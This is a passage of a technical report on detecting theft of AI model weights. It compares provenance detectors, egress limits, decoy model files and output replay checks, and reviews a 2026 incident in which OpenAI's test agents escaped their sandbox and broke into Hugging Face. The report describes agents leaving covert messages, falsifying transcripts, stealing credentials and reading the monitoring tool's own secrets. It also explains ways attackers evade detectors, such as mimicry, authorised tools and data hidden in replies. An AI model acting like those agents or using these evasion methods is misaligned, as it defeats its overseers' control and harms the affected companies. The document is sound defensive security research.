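| Magic | 3 of 16 | 7,200 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Flash | 4 of 16 | 6,122 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Orthrus | 0 of 16 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Kairos | 2 of 16 | 5,320 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| NodLink | 11.4 of 12 | 1,543 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

These figures are averages over ten runs; NodLink's are for processes and the others are for nodes. Four of the detectors did about as well as guessing, but the log contained enough evidence to do better, since NodLink caught 95% of the malicious processes and flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. The difference between those rates means the distance between the two groups must have been at least 0.82, although 12 processes are a small sample.

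Xiao and colleagues explain that the thief's behaviour appeared in the training data, but so rarely that NodLink flagged it as an anomaly. NodLink also measures how unusual a process's command line and files are, whereas Flash, Orthrus and Kairos use names only to predict types, which is probably why they classified the theft as normal.

When trained on clean data from the sandbox, NodLink flagged about three quarters of the malicious processes and about the same share of the harmless ones. So it did much better with contaminated data from the right machine than with clean data from another one. This is mildly encouraging for an AI company, which can't be certain that its clusters are free of intruders when it starts training a detector.

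However, NodLink's success depended on the thief's activity being rare, and even then fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct. A thief who regularly used the approved copying program would leave only common activity and familiar command lines.

### Tests by the detectors' developers

Several developers have tested provenance detectors against attackers who imitate ordinary activity to evade them, almost always on the DARPA recordings. Xiao and colleagues did not test this kind of attacker.

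The most demanding of these tests is in *R-CAID* (Goyal, Wang and Bates, 2024), which assumes an attacker who knows the model, its training data and the test data. The system links each node directly to its root causes, the points where the node's recorded history begins. Goyal, Wang and Bates reason that intruders can disguise what they do after a break-in but can't change how they got in.

The table shows the lowest AUC in each test, leaving out cases where the attacker also tampered with training data or harmless activity. *MirGuard* (2025) presents a newer detector and compares it with older ones.

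| Detector | Tested by | Recording | AUC without mimicry | Lowest AUC with mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CAID | Its developers | THEIA | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| R-CAID | Its developers | TRACE | 0.990 | 0.660 |
| Magic | Its developers | TRACE | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Magic | MirGuard's developers | Probably CADETS | 0.997 | 0.745 |
| Flash | MirGuard's developers | Probably CADETS | 0.978 | 0.828 |
| MirGuard | Its developers | Probably CADETS | 0.999 | 0.972 |

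Against mimicry on THEIA, R-CAID could still find every malicious process at a false-positive rate of 10%. On TRACE, its AUC fell to about what an ordinary graph neural network achieved without mimicry (0.645), although it still found more than half of the malicious processes without a false alarm. Goyal, Wang and Bates limited how many changes the attacker could make because each one took so long to compute, and they acknowledge that an attacker with more resources might do better. But they also allowed changes that might be impossible on a real computer, which made their attacker unrealistically strong.

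The two tests of Magic are hard to reconcile. In *MAGIC* (2023), the attacker did not know the model's parameters and got no feedback from it. The AUC stayed at or above 0.999 unless the attacker also altered about 161,000 harmless items, which lowered it only to 0.994. The developers doubt that an ordinary attacker could do this and say it would leave obvious traces.

*MirGuard* reports much larger losses for Magic, but MirGuard's developers had a reason to show that older detectors were weak, as Magic's did to show that their own was strong. MirGuard's developers also concede that changes as extensive as those in their hardest test would be hard to make without being noticed. In their mildest test, Magic and Flash still had an AUC of at least 0.92. Both papers use the generous labels that count thousands of neighbouring nodes as malicious, so the near-perfect starting scores are doubtful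 too.

Other developers report that mimicry did not hide the attack:

- **Flash** kept the attack's average score above its alarm threshold in its original evaluation.
- **ProvAgent** learns what each kind of program normally does and flags a process whose behaviour doesn't match its identity. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection on the CADETS recording, and argues that borrowed behaviour can make a process look more suspicious.
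- **ProvFusion**, the detector that combines several scores by vote, lost only a modest amount of accuracy according to *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges*.

All three tests reused the mimicry that Goyal, Han and colleagues had developed against earlier detectors. The tests therefore provide little evidence about an attacker who prepares for the particular detector a company uses, as a state group trying to steal a frontier model's weights might.

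Kairos's developers tested it on a published recording of a disguised attack. Kairos detected the attack but reported only a small part of it, and the developers later found that the recording contained only that part. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the disguise would have hidden the rest.

### Using an authorised program

In these tests, attackers try to make malicious processes resemble harmless ones. An employee who steals weights with the approved copying program doesn't need to disguise the process, because it already has the right name, account and history. An outsider who takes over a copying job gets most of these advantages. An AI agent with legitimate access to the weights would have much the same advantages as the employee.

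Defences that look for a mismatch between a program and its behaviour would lose much of their value. ProvAgent could find that a copying program was behaving as copying programs do. R-CAID might still help with a hijacked job, because the graph could connect the job to the outside address from which the intruder broke in, but only if the takeover happened on a monitored host. It would be less useful against an insider, whose history would lead back to an ordinary login.

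No published work appears to test a provenance detector on an insider who steals data using only authorised tools. NoDoze's staged insider used a script that was new to the organisation. The hijacked Firefox browser described earlier, whose malicious connections Kairos missed, is perhaps the closest case.

Kairos argues that mimicry is difficult because attackers must know the host's normal behaviour well and keep to it while still achieving their goal. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who needs to install a backdoor, but it is much weaker for weight theft, because an employee may already know how the cluster normally behaves, and copying weights is part of that behaviour.

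In the worst case, the distance is zero. Suppose an employee uses the usual program to send the usual files to a cloud storage service, but to a private account instead of the company's. If the host's log contains only the service's address, the theft looks the same as an authorised upload. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would then catch 0.1% of such thefts, no better than choosing transfers at random. Changing the detector's model could not improve this, but logging the receiving account's name could bring the distance close to 1.

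### What a weight thief cannot avoid

A thief may be able to avoid unfamiliar programs and accounts, so evidence of what the theft itself requires is more useful. The table lists four features that most thefts through a company's hosts would share. The entries are inferences from how the detectors work.

| Feature of the theft | Does the host's log record it? | Do the learned detectors use it? |
|---|---|---|
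| It takes the weights from a file or from a running process | Usually for files, but not for weights already in memory | Yes, though the read may look ordinary |
| It moves enough data for a usable copy | Yes, if the collector keeps the size of each read and send | No, except that some count events |
| It sends the data somewhere the company does not control | The address, which may belong to a shared service | Several take the address as an input, but few judge whether the program should be using it |
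| It serves no legitimate purpose | No, although job requests and approvals may help | No |

The gap in the second row is probably the easiest to close, because collectors can record how much data each call moves, but volume is useful only where ordinary traffic is steady. Suppose a storage host sends an average of 10 terabytes a day, with daily totals that follow a bell curve, and a thief copies an extra 280 gigabytes in one day, roughly the size of the weights alone in the 840-gigabyte checkpoint described earlier. The next table assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% and varies only how much the totals normally change from day to day.

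| Standard deviation of daily traffic | Distance *D* | Share of thefts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 0.11 | 0.25% |
| 50 GB | 0.99 | 99% |

The same theft is almost invisible on the first host but obvious on the second. A research cluster is probably more like the first host, and a serving cluster between releases more like the second. Measuring each program and destination separately would help on both, especially for evaluation jobs, which normally send out very little data. A company could also cap outgoing data, which doesn't require judging whether a transfer looks normal.

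Even an exact byte count may not reveal theft through the nightly backup. A thief who redirected the backup instead of adding a second copy would leave the total unchanged. The evidence would be the new destination and the files missing from the company's own storage. The storage service's records would show that the files were missing, but a detector that watches only the host would not see those records.

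Checking job requests and approvals could expose a hijacked program, but an insider may have a plausible request on file. A reviewer would then have to check whether the requested work was real and whether the copy went only to the destinations listed in the request.

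## Which alarms fired in the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company reported a theft of model weights or said it used provenance graphs. The case is useful because both companies described which alarms went off and how their staff responded. It also shows how suspicious activity can look acceptable when it is part of a job someone requested.

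### The signals at OpenAI

The agents in the July intrusion were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. They were supposed to work separately, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to leave messages for each other. Agents in earlier training runs had done the same. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence:

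| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None described |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, which probes many network ports to see what answers | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the package service | Staff found that someone had gained administrator access, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
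| July 11–13 | Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI lists no alert of its own |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related calls, meaning requests that involve accounts and permissions | Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

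The June alert was about network activity, and the July 19 alert was about accounts. The July 5 investigation began because the agents had used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI does not describe any of these alarms as based on a chain of processes and files, which is the evidence a provenance detector would use.

The defenders were partly lucky that there was an outage, because a thief quietly copying a checkpoint would have no reason to overload anything. Agents had gained administrator access to the service on June 26 and kept it for more than a week.

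Investigators also needed records from both companies to connect the two investigations. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had seen the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. A provenance graph of OpenAI's hosts would have ended at the outgoing connections, so investigators would still have needed to compare these details.

### What Hugging Face noticed

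Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its anomaly detection uses language models to sort security telemetry, the records its systems send to the security team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating several of these signals exposed the compromise. The company doesn't say which signals or how many false alarms came with them, so its success is hard to compare with the triage tests described earlier.

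Detection came too late to prevent serious losses. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, and downloaded private source code about 44 hours later, at 00:50 on Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last recorded action at 14:14 that Monday, after the security team had cut off network access.

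Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the weekend slowed the response, although the company does not say so. Defenders had 44 hours to stop the attacker, who was still exploring, before the source code was stolen. An employee who already had access to model weights would not need to explore and might start copying at once.

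After the intrusion, Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack from recorded events. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* gives the total as 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The company says the reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

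The investigators recovered the agents' own logs from a sandbox the agents had used, then matched them with records from Hugging Face's platform. A company investigating stolen weights might not have such logs, because most thieves will not leave a history of their commands where the victim can read it. Its investigators would then depend much more on host records, which contain far more harmless activity.

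### Warnings that staff had and activity they missed

OpenAI's monitoring failed in different ways at different times. In May and June, people saw signs of the problem but did not stop it. From July 8 until July 19, OpenAI's account lists no alerts. An alert fired on July 19, but the response took hours.

The June 27 decision is the most instructive for anyone guarding weights. The port sweep was real, and the responders correctly traced it to an approved evaluation. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the test. But the responders also found that the run was using the package service as a message board and a route to other parts of the network, which the test was not supposed to allow.

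An AI company could make the same mistake with a checkpoint if an analyst closed an alarm about an evaluation job just because someone had approved the job.

Staff's findings from May and June did not reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Their team repaired the package service, and evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

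Of the two accounts OpenAI released in August, the technical report says some of the early warnings "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter article says they "should have".

The days that followed look more like a failure to detect. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but OpenAI does not say that the block set off an alarm. The agent then found another way out. A blocked connection can be a useful warning, particularly if it comes from a job that has no reason to use the internet.

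Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the evaluation. This fairly describes July 8 to 13. It explains June 27 less convincingly, because the tool worked that day and staff let the run continue. More sensors might have helped in July, but they would not have changed the June decision unless they had also changed what staff believed an evaluation was allowed to do.

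The July 19 response shows how much can happen between an alert and a decision. These times are from OpenAI's timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The alert fired |
| 14:43 | Agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors |
| 15:59 | Agents gained full control of a host |
| 16:48 | An agent created an administrator account |
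| 17:37 | Responders began stopping the evaluation runs |

During the delay of 5 hours and 34 minutes, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could have carried about 25 terabytes, enough for eight copies of a three-terabyte model. As far as OpenAI reports, the agents did not copy weights in that time, but a thief might have finished doing so long before anyone intervened.

### What OpenAI is adding

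OpenAI says it is expanding its monitoring and has already made some of the changes. Those closest to host and network detection are:

- **More host-level sensors** to detect unusual workloads, attempts to gain greater privileges and other suspicious behaviour.
- **A common monitoring baseline** across research environments, covering accounts and permissions, networks, and the systems that manage the clusters.
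- **Exfiltration and volume detection** on approved network connections, along with intrusion detection.
- **Tripwires and automated probes**, which respectively try to lure intruders into revealing themselves and check that the controls still work.

It is also restricting outgoing connections to a short list of destinations and developing tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task. Restricting connections could stop a theft even if no detector flagged it. The plan to watch approved connections is sensible because in the July intrusion the agents reached outside systems through a service they were supposed to use.

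OpenAI does not name the detection methods or say how many false alarms it expects. "Host-level sensors" could mean anything from a collector that flags a few dangerous actions to one that records enough for a full provenance graph. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI considers provenance detection useful, and no evidence of how well it works.

OpenAI also aims for its systems that monitor models' written reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. For severe alarms, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

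If the same rule had covered the July 19 alert, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets, according to the timeline. But an hour is longer than the roughly 40 minutes that a fast copy of the weights could take. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would help if it happened quickly.

A pause-by-default rule also needs a detector with few false alarms, or the company would have to interrupt legitimate jobs constantly.

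OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring of the same behaviour. OpenAI gives no similar estimate for the new host sensors. Reasoning monitors also would not detect an employee who copied weights with an ordinary program.

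### What the case says about host records

A provenance detector might have worked best on the host that ran the package service. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran their own code there on June 29, six days before the July 5 alert. Such a service should use a fairly regular set of programs, files and connections, so unfamiliar commands could have stood out. This is an inference from the timeline, and the detector would have needed clean training data from before the agents began misusing the service.

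The attack would have been harder to detect in the agents' own sandboxes, because agents there wrote and ran new code as part of the test and were allowed to connect to the package service. If a company could record only some hosts in detail, the July intrusion would be a reason to choose shared services over sandboxes. For weights, that would mean starting with the storage hosts and the programs that distribute checkpoints.

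Host records could also help check what agents appear to have done. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to examine the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications in the recorded actions. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors ultimately received.

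These statements do not necessarily conflict, because they may refer to different records or samples. Either way, a transcript from inside an agent's working environment should not be the only evidence of what the agent ran. A log from the host's kernel would be an independent record, at least until agents gained control of a host on July 19.

A forward search from each checkpoint in a provenance graph might also have made copies easier to find during the clean-up after the incident. By July 23, OpenAI had reported shutting down all workloads that used the family of models behind the attack and had locked down the weights. On July 29 it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family that received little traffic. It also moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed available copies from their original locations.

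The incident is a poor test of whether a detector could catch a careful thief. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. An employee copying one checkpoint would leave much less activity to find. OpenAI also reports little evidence that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, whereas someone stealing weights would probably try to avoid notice.

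The accounts do not support an estimate of detection accuracy either, because neither company reports its total number of alarms or the share that were false. Wijk and colleagues did not review OpenAI's investigation process or confirm the claims in its report, so the history of OpenAI's alerts comes from the company's own account.

The transfers also differed from a theft of model weights. One private dataset that the agents took from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes, about a quarter of 1% of the 280 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example checkpoint. It was also transferred into OpenAI's cluster, while stolen weights would have to be transferred out. The incident therefore provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's new volume detection would flag such a theft.

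## Limits on outgoing data, decoy files and checks on model output

OpenAI's planned volume detection works on network traffic, so it could flag a large transfer even if every process on the host looked ordinary. A company can also defend against weight theft without a provenance graph by capping the data that leaves a cluster, planting decoy model files, or checking its model's replies for hidden data.

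### Capping outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. When Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, it argued that the size of a model's weights can help the defender. A thief has to move terabytes to steal a frontier model. If ordinary outgoing traffic is low, the thief must either send the weights slowly or use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed.

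The time a transfer takes is

*t* = 8*S* / *r*,

where *S* is the size in bytes and *r* the rate in bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table's last column assumes that defenders need 5 hours and 34 minutes to act, as OpenAI did after its alert on July 19.

| Limit | Time to move 2 terabytes | Share gone before defenders act |
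|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | All |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 12.5% |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 1.25% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 0.125% |

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) find that compression reduces the data a thief must move, so a real theft could be faster than the table suggests.

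A slow theft also gives defenders more chances to notice it. If they had a 2% chance of noticing it each day, a thief limited to 100 megabits a second would have a 96% chance of finishing undetected, but one limited to 1 megabit a second would have about a 2% chance. The real difference may be smaller, because a slower transfer is probably less noticeable on any given day.

A cap on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. One megabit a second allows only about 11 gigabytes a day, while an inference provider may send out hundreds. A thief who could use all of a 300-gigabyte daily cap could take 2 terabytes in about a week. Low limits are therefore more practical for storage and training hosts than for servers that answer customers.

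The cap also has to cover the cluster's total traffic. If 10,000 servers were each allowed to send 1 megabit a second, together they could send 10 gigabits a second, and an attacker could copy out the weights in under half an hour.

### What Anthropic publishes about its limits

In its full 2025 report, Anthropic called the limits preliminary and "experimental", unlike most of its other controls, which followed established practice. It also reported that setting the limits improved detection and response, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

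Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists egress limits first among ten notable controls for protecting weights. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the next edition, the limits are still on the list, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits have important exceptions. Anthropic's descriptions of the limits also omit the rate, so the company can't be placed in the table above.

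Two other controls on the February list cover thefts that an egress limit could miss. One blocks staff and programs from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's control. It should stop an employee from sending a checkpoint to a private account, even if that account and the company's own storage share a network address. The other rejects requests for sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. It should stop a thief from using a stolen cloud key on an outside computer.

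The strictest limit on outgoing data is a network with no outside connection. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". Those systems would still send some data out in replies to customers.

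### Decoy model files

Security teams have long planted decoys called canaries, such as a fake password that no honest user would have a reason to try. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* applies the idea to models in four steps:

1. A security engineer obtains a unique internet hostname from an alert service.
2. Software adds code to a copy of a model file, so that loading the file also looks up the hostname.
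3. The engineer stores the copy where authorised users are unlikely to go.
4. If someone loads the file, the lookup reaches the service, which alerts the security team.

The file still works as a model, so the person loading it may notice nothing. Because each decoy has its own hostname, the alert also shows which one they loaded. The alarm works even on a thief's own computer, where neither a host log nor an egress limit could provide evidence, as long as that computer can look up internet names.

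The alarm goes off only when someone loads the file, which may be after the thief has copied everything. It also depends on Pickle, a Python file format whose files can run code when loaded. This is a well-known security risk, and NVIDIA itself prefers safer formats such as safetensors. A company that had moved all its models to a safer format would have to keep a file in the old format to use this kind of canary, and that file might look out of place.

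Decoys are much better at catching intruders who search than insiders who know what they want. Suppose a company has nine real models and one decoy that all look equally attractive. An intruder who loads one model at random has a 10% chance of setting off the alarm, and an intruder who loads five has a 50% chance. An employee who goes straight to a real model won't set it off. Decoys might have exposed the July intruders while they explored Hugging Face's systems.

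A company could also set an alarm on any read of the decoy, using the host's log or the storage service's records. This would work with any file format and could give a warning before the transfer began. Unlike an alarm on a real checkpoint, it should produce false alarms only from jobs that read everything, such as backups and virus scans, and from AI agents that browse storage during their work. NVIDIA says well-placed canaries have few false positives but gives no measured rate.

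### Replaying a sample of replies

Output checks address a leak that egress limits cannot stop, in which a compromised inference server hides pieces of the weights in its replies. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible choice, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same weights, input and seed should therefore produce the same token again, and the checks rely on this.

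In the design by Rinberg and colleagues, the provider logs every input and reply, along with the seed used to generate the reply. A separate, trusted server then picks a random sample of these records and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. The server can process a complete reply in one pass, which uses the hardware roughly three to five times more efficiently than generating the reply one token at a time.

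Even an honest server's output will not match the replay exactly. GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen. This made the outcome uncertain for only about 2% of tokens in Rinberg and colleagues' experiments. The trusted server therefore accepts a token if rounding could plausibly have produced it and flags it otherwise.

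The number of acceptable tokens limits how much data an attacker can hide without being flagged, whatever method the attacker uses. If the trusted server would accept *n* tokens at a position, that position can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of hidden data, so one acceptable token allows none and two allow one bit. As a simplified example, if 2% of positions had two acceptable tokens and the rest had one, the output could carry at most 0.02 bits per token on average. Without the check, each token from a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens could carry up to 17 bits, or 850 times as much.

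Rinberg and colleagues measured a looser limit on real models, using 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. In their example, the check increased the time needed to send out a terabyte of weights from about a day to more than 200 days. Two terabytes would take over 400 days with the same traffic, and the model might be out of date by then.

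The false-alarm rate is less clear because the paper gives two figures. Its abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. The difference matters because the check judges each token separately. If false positives were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01%, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%. Rinberg and colleagues let the provider decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an investigation.

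The provider would have to check only a tiny share of its traffic. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends a terabyte of text a day as 500 million messages of about 2 kilobytes each. If 1% of the messages carried hidden data, a random sample of 0.03% of all messages would include about 1,500 with hidden data.

However, the guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot tamper with the trusted server, alter the log without leaving a trace, or predict which replies the provider will check. It also covers only data hidden in replies, so the replay would not detect an employee copying a checkpoint to a storage service.

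### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker might alter each reply so little that none looks suspicious on its own. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine evidence across replies with an e-process, a running score that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the traffic is harmless, the score's expected value is at most 1 whenever the company chooses to stop and look, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. With *α* = 0.005, the alarm threshold is 200.

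The score behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the gambler has no advantage and is very unlikely ever to turn one dollar into 200. After each reply, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it does not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often harmless replies contain one, and *λ* is the size of the bet. The monitor chooses *λ* using only earlier replies, since it would be cheating to set the bet after seeing the result.

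In an invented example with *q* = 0.1 and *λ* = 2, a suspicious reply multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8.

| Replies checked | Score if 1 in 10 is suspicious | Score if 3 in 10 are suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 21 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 98 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 449 |

No reply in the last column is strong evidence by itself, but by the fortieth the score has passed 200.

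Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that between 41% and 87% of harmless replies, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch, so counting them all would reveal little. They give more attention to mismatches where the right token should have been the clear choice, which rounding seldom causes. The monitor averages seven scores, each with a different cutoff for how clear the choice should have been.

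The cutoffs for each model were set using 125 harmless replies, and the normal rates were estimated from another 125. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. This limit allows for a 0.5% chance that the estimated rates were too low.

For each attack, they then tested 1,000 streams of 250 replies, drawn repeatedly from recorded replies. When the attacker did not know the seeds, the e-process detected every stream on all four models, usually within 6 to 14 replies. An attacker who knew the seeds was much harder to catch. The next table gives the share of streams from this second attacker that were detected within 250 replies, with the hidden data in bits per token in brackets.

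| Model | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

These tests produced no false alarms. Detection mostly failed on two models, both of them mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Their honest replies contained more mismatches, including more of the kind that should be rare, which made the attack harder to detect. Four models are too few to show that this design is the cause, but the result is a concern because many large models use it.

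The missed attacks would still be very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, sending 2 terabytes would take about 530 trillion tokens. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would need almost a year and a half to send that much, even if every reply were compromised. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that passwords and encryption keys are small enough to leak much sooner.

They also compared the e-process with an alarm triggered by the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classifier flags as dangerous. That alarm missed every stream from the attacker who lacked the seeds and went off on every matching harmless stream. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues never proposed sounding an alarm on a single token, but it shows why a provider needs a good rule for combining the evidence.

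If a company runs a separate e-process on each of 1,000 servers, each with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it should expect no more than ten of them ever to do so. By contrast, a provenance detector that uses its highest validation score as the threshold will keep raising false alarms for as long as it runs. The e-process guarantee assumes that prompts, model and serving software stay as they were during calibration. A new release could require recalibration, which would add up to another 1% chance of a false alarm on each server, and a change in customers' prompts could weaken the guarantee without anyone noticing.

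### From research to production

Anthropic has started to use a related check. Its *Previous goals* list describes a project, originally called "provable inference", to show that a reply came from a specific set of weights. The stated purpose was to detect attackers who had modified a model to sabotage the company's work or to use the model for their own ends. The list does not mention detecting theft as a purpose of the project.

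In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on production inference. While building it, the company also began adding digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and these have so far caught one harmless fault. This work suggests the idea can work at scale, but Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the prototype or a limit on how much data an attacker could still hide. The company may also be thinking about theft, since Keri Warr of Anthropic is an author of both papers on detecting weight exfiltration.

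### Tracing an alarm back to a process

Provenance graphs may be most useful for explaining alarms that other systems raise. Suppose network equipment reports that a storage host has sent 300 gigabytes to a new address. The network record does not identify the program responsible, but an analyst can find the same connection in the host's graph and trace it back to the process that opened it, the files that process had read, the account it ran under and the program that started it.

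If the trail leads to a scheduled backup and a storage server the company has just installed, the alarm is probably false. If it leads from a checkpoint to a command shell that someone opened through a remote login, the analyst has good reason to cut the connection at once. A forward search from the checkpoint can then show whether the same person made other copies.

Explaining one connection is much easier for the analyst than detecting the theft from the graph alone, because a detector has to pick that connection out from millions of harmless events. NoDoze has the same advantage because it starts from another product's alarms, which it ranks by their history.

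Alarms from the other measures can also be starting points for tracing activity in the graph. When a canary file triggers an alarm on an outside computer, the file's hostname identifies the decoy, and the graph may show who read that file weeks earlier, if the company has kept the records. When an output check fails, the graph of the inference server may show which process changed the serving software.

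It can still be hard to trace a transfer to its source. If hosts share a gateway to the internet, the network record may show only the gateway's address, and the analyst will need the gateway's log to find the right host. The host's log may also be incomplete, but if the network record shows 300 gigabytes sent and the host's log accounts for only ten, the gap is a sign of tampering or lost events.

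The last table compares the measures. The entries for false alarms and compromised hosts are partly inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | Evidence | Thefts covered | Main source of false alarms | What remains if the host is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress limit | Amount of outgoing traffic | Large transfers over the capped network, whichever program sends them | Releases, backups and other large transfers | The cap, if separate network equipment enforces it |
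| Decoy file | A read or load of a file with no ordinary use | Searches by intruders who do not know which files are real | Backups, scans and browsing agents | An alert if the thief loads the decoy on a connected computer |
| Output check, with or without an e-process | Differences between replies and a trusted replay | Data hidden in an inference server's replies | Rounding, new software and changes in prompts | The check, if the log and the replay server are separate and secure |
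| Host provenance | Chains of processes, files and connections | Copying through monitored hosts, especially by unfamiliar programs | New, rare or renamed work | Records that left the host before the intruder took control |
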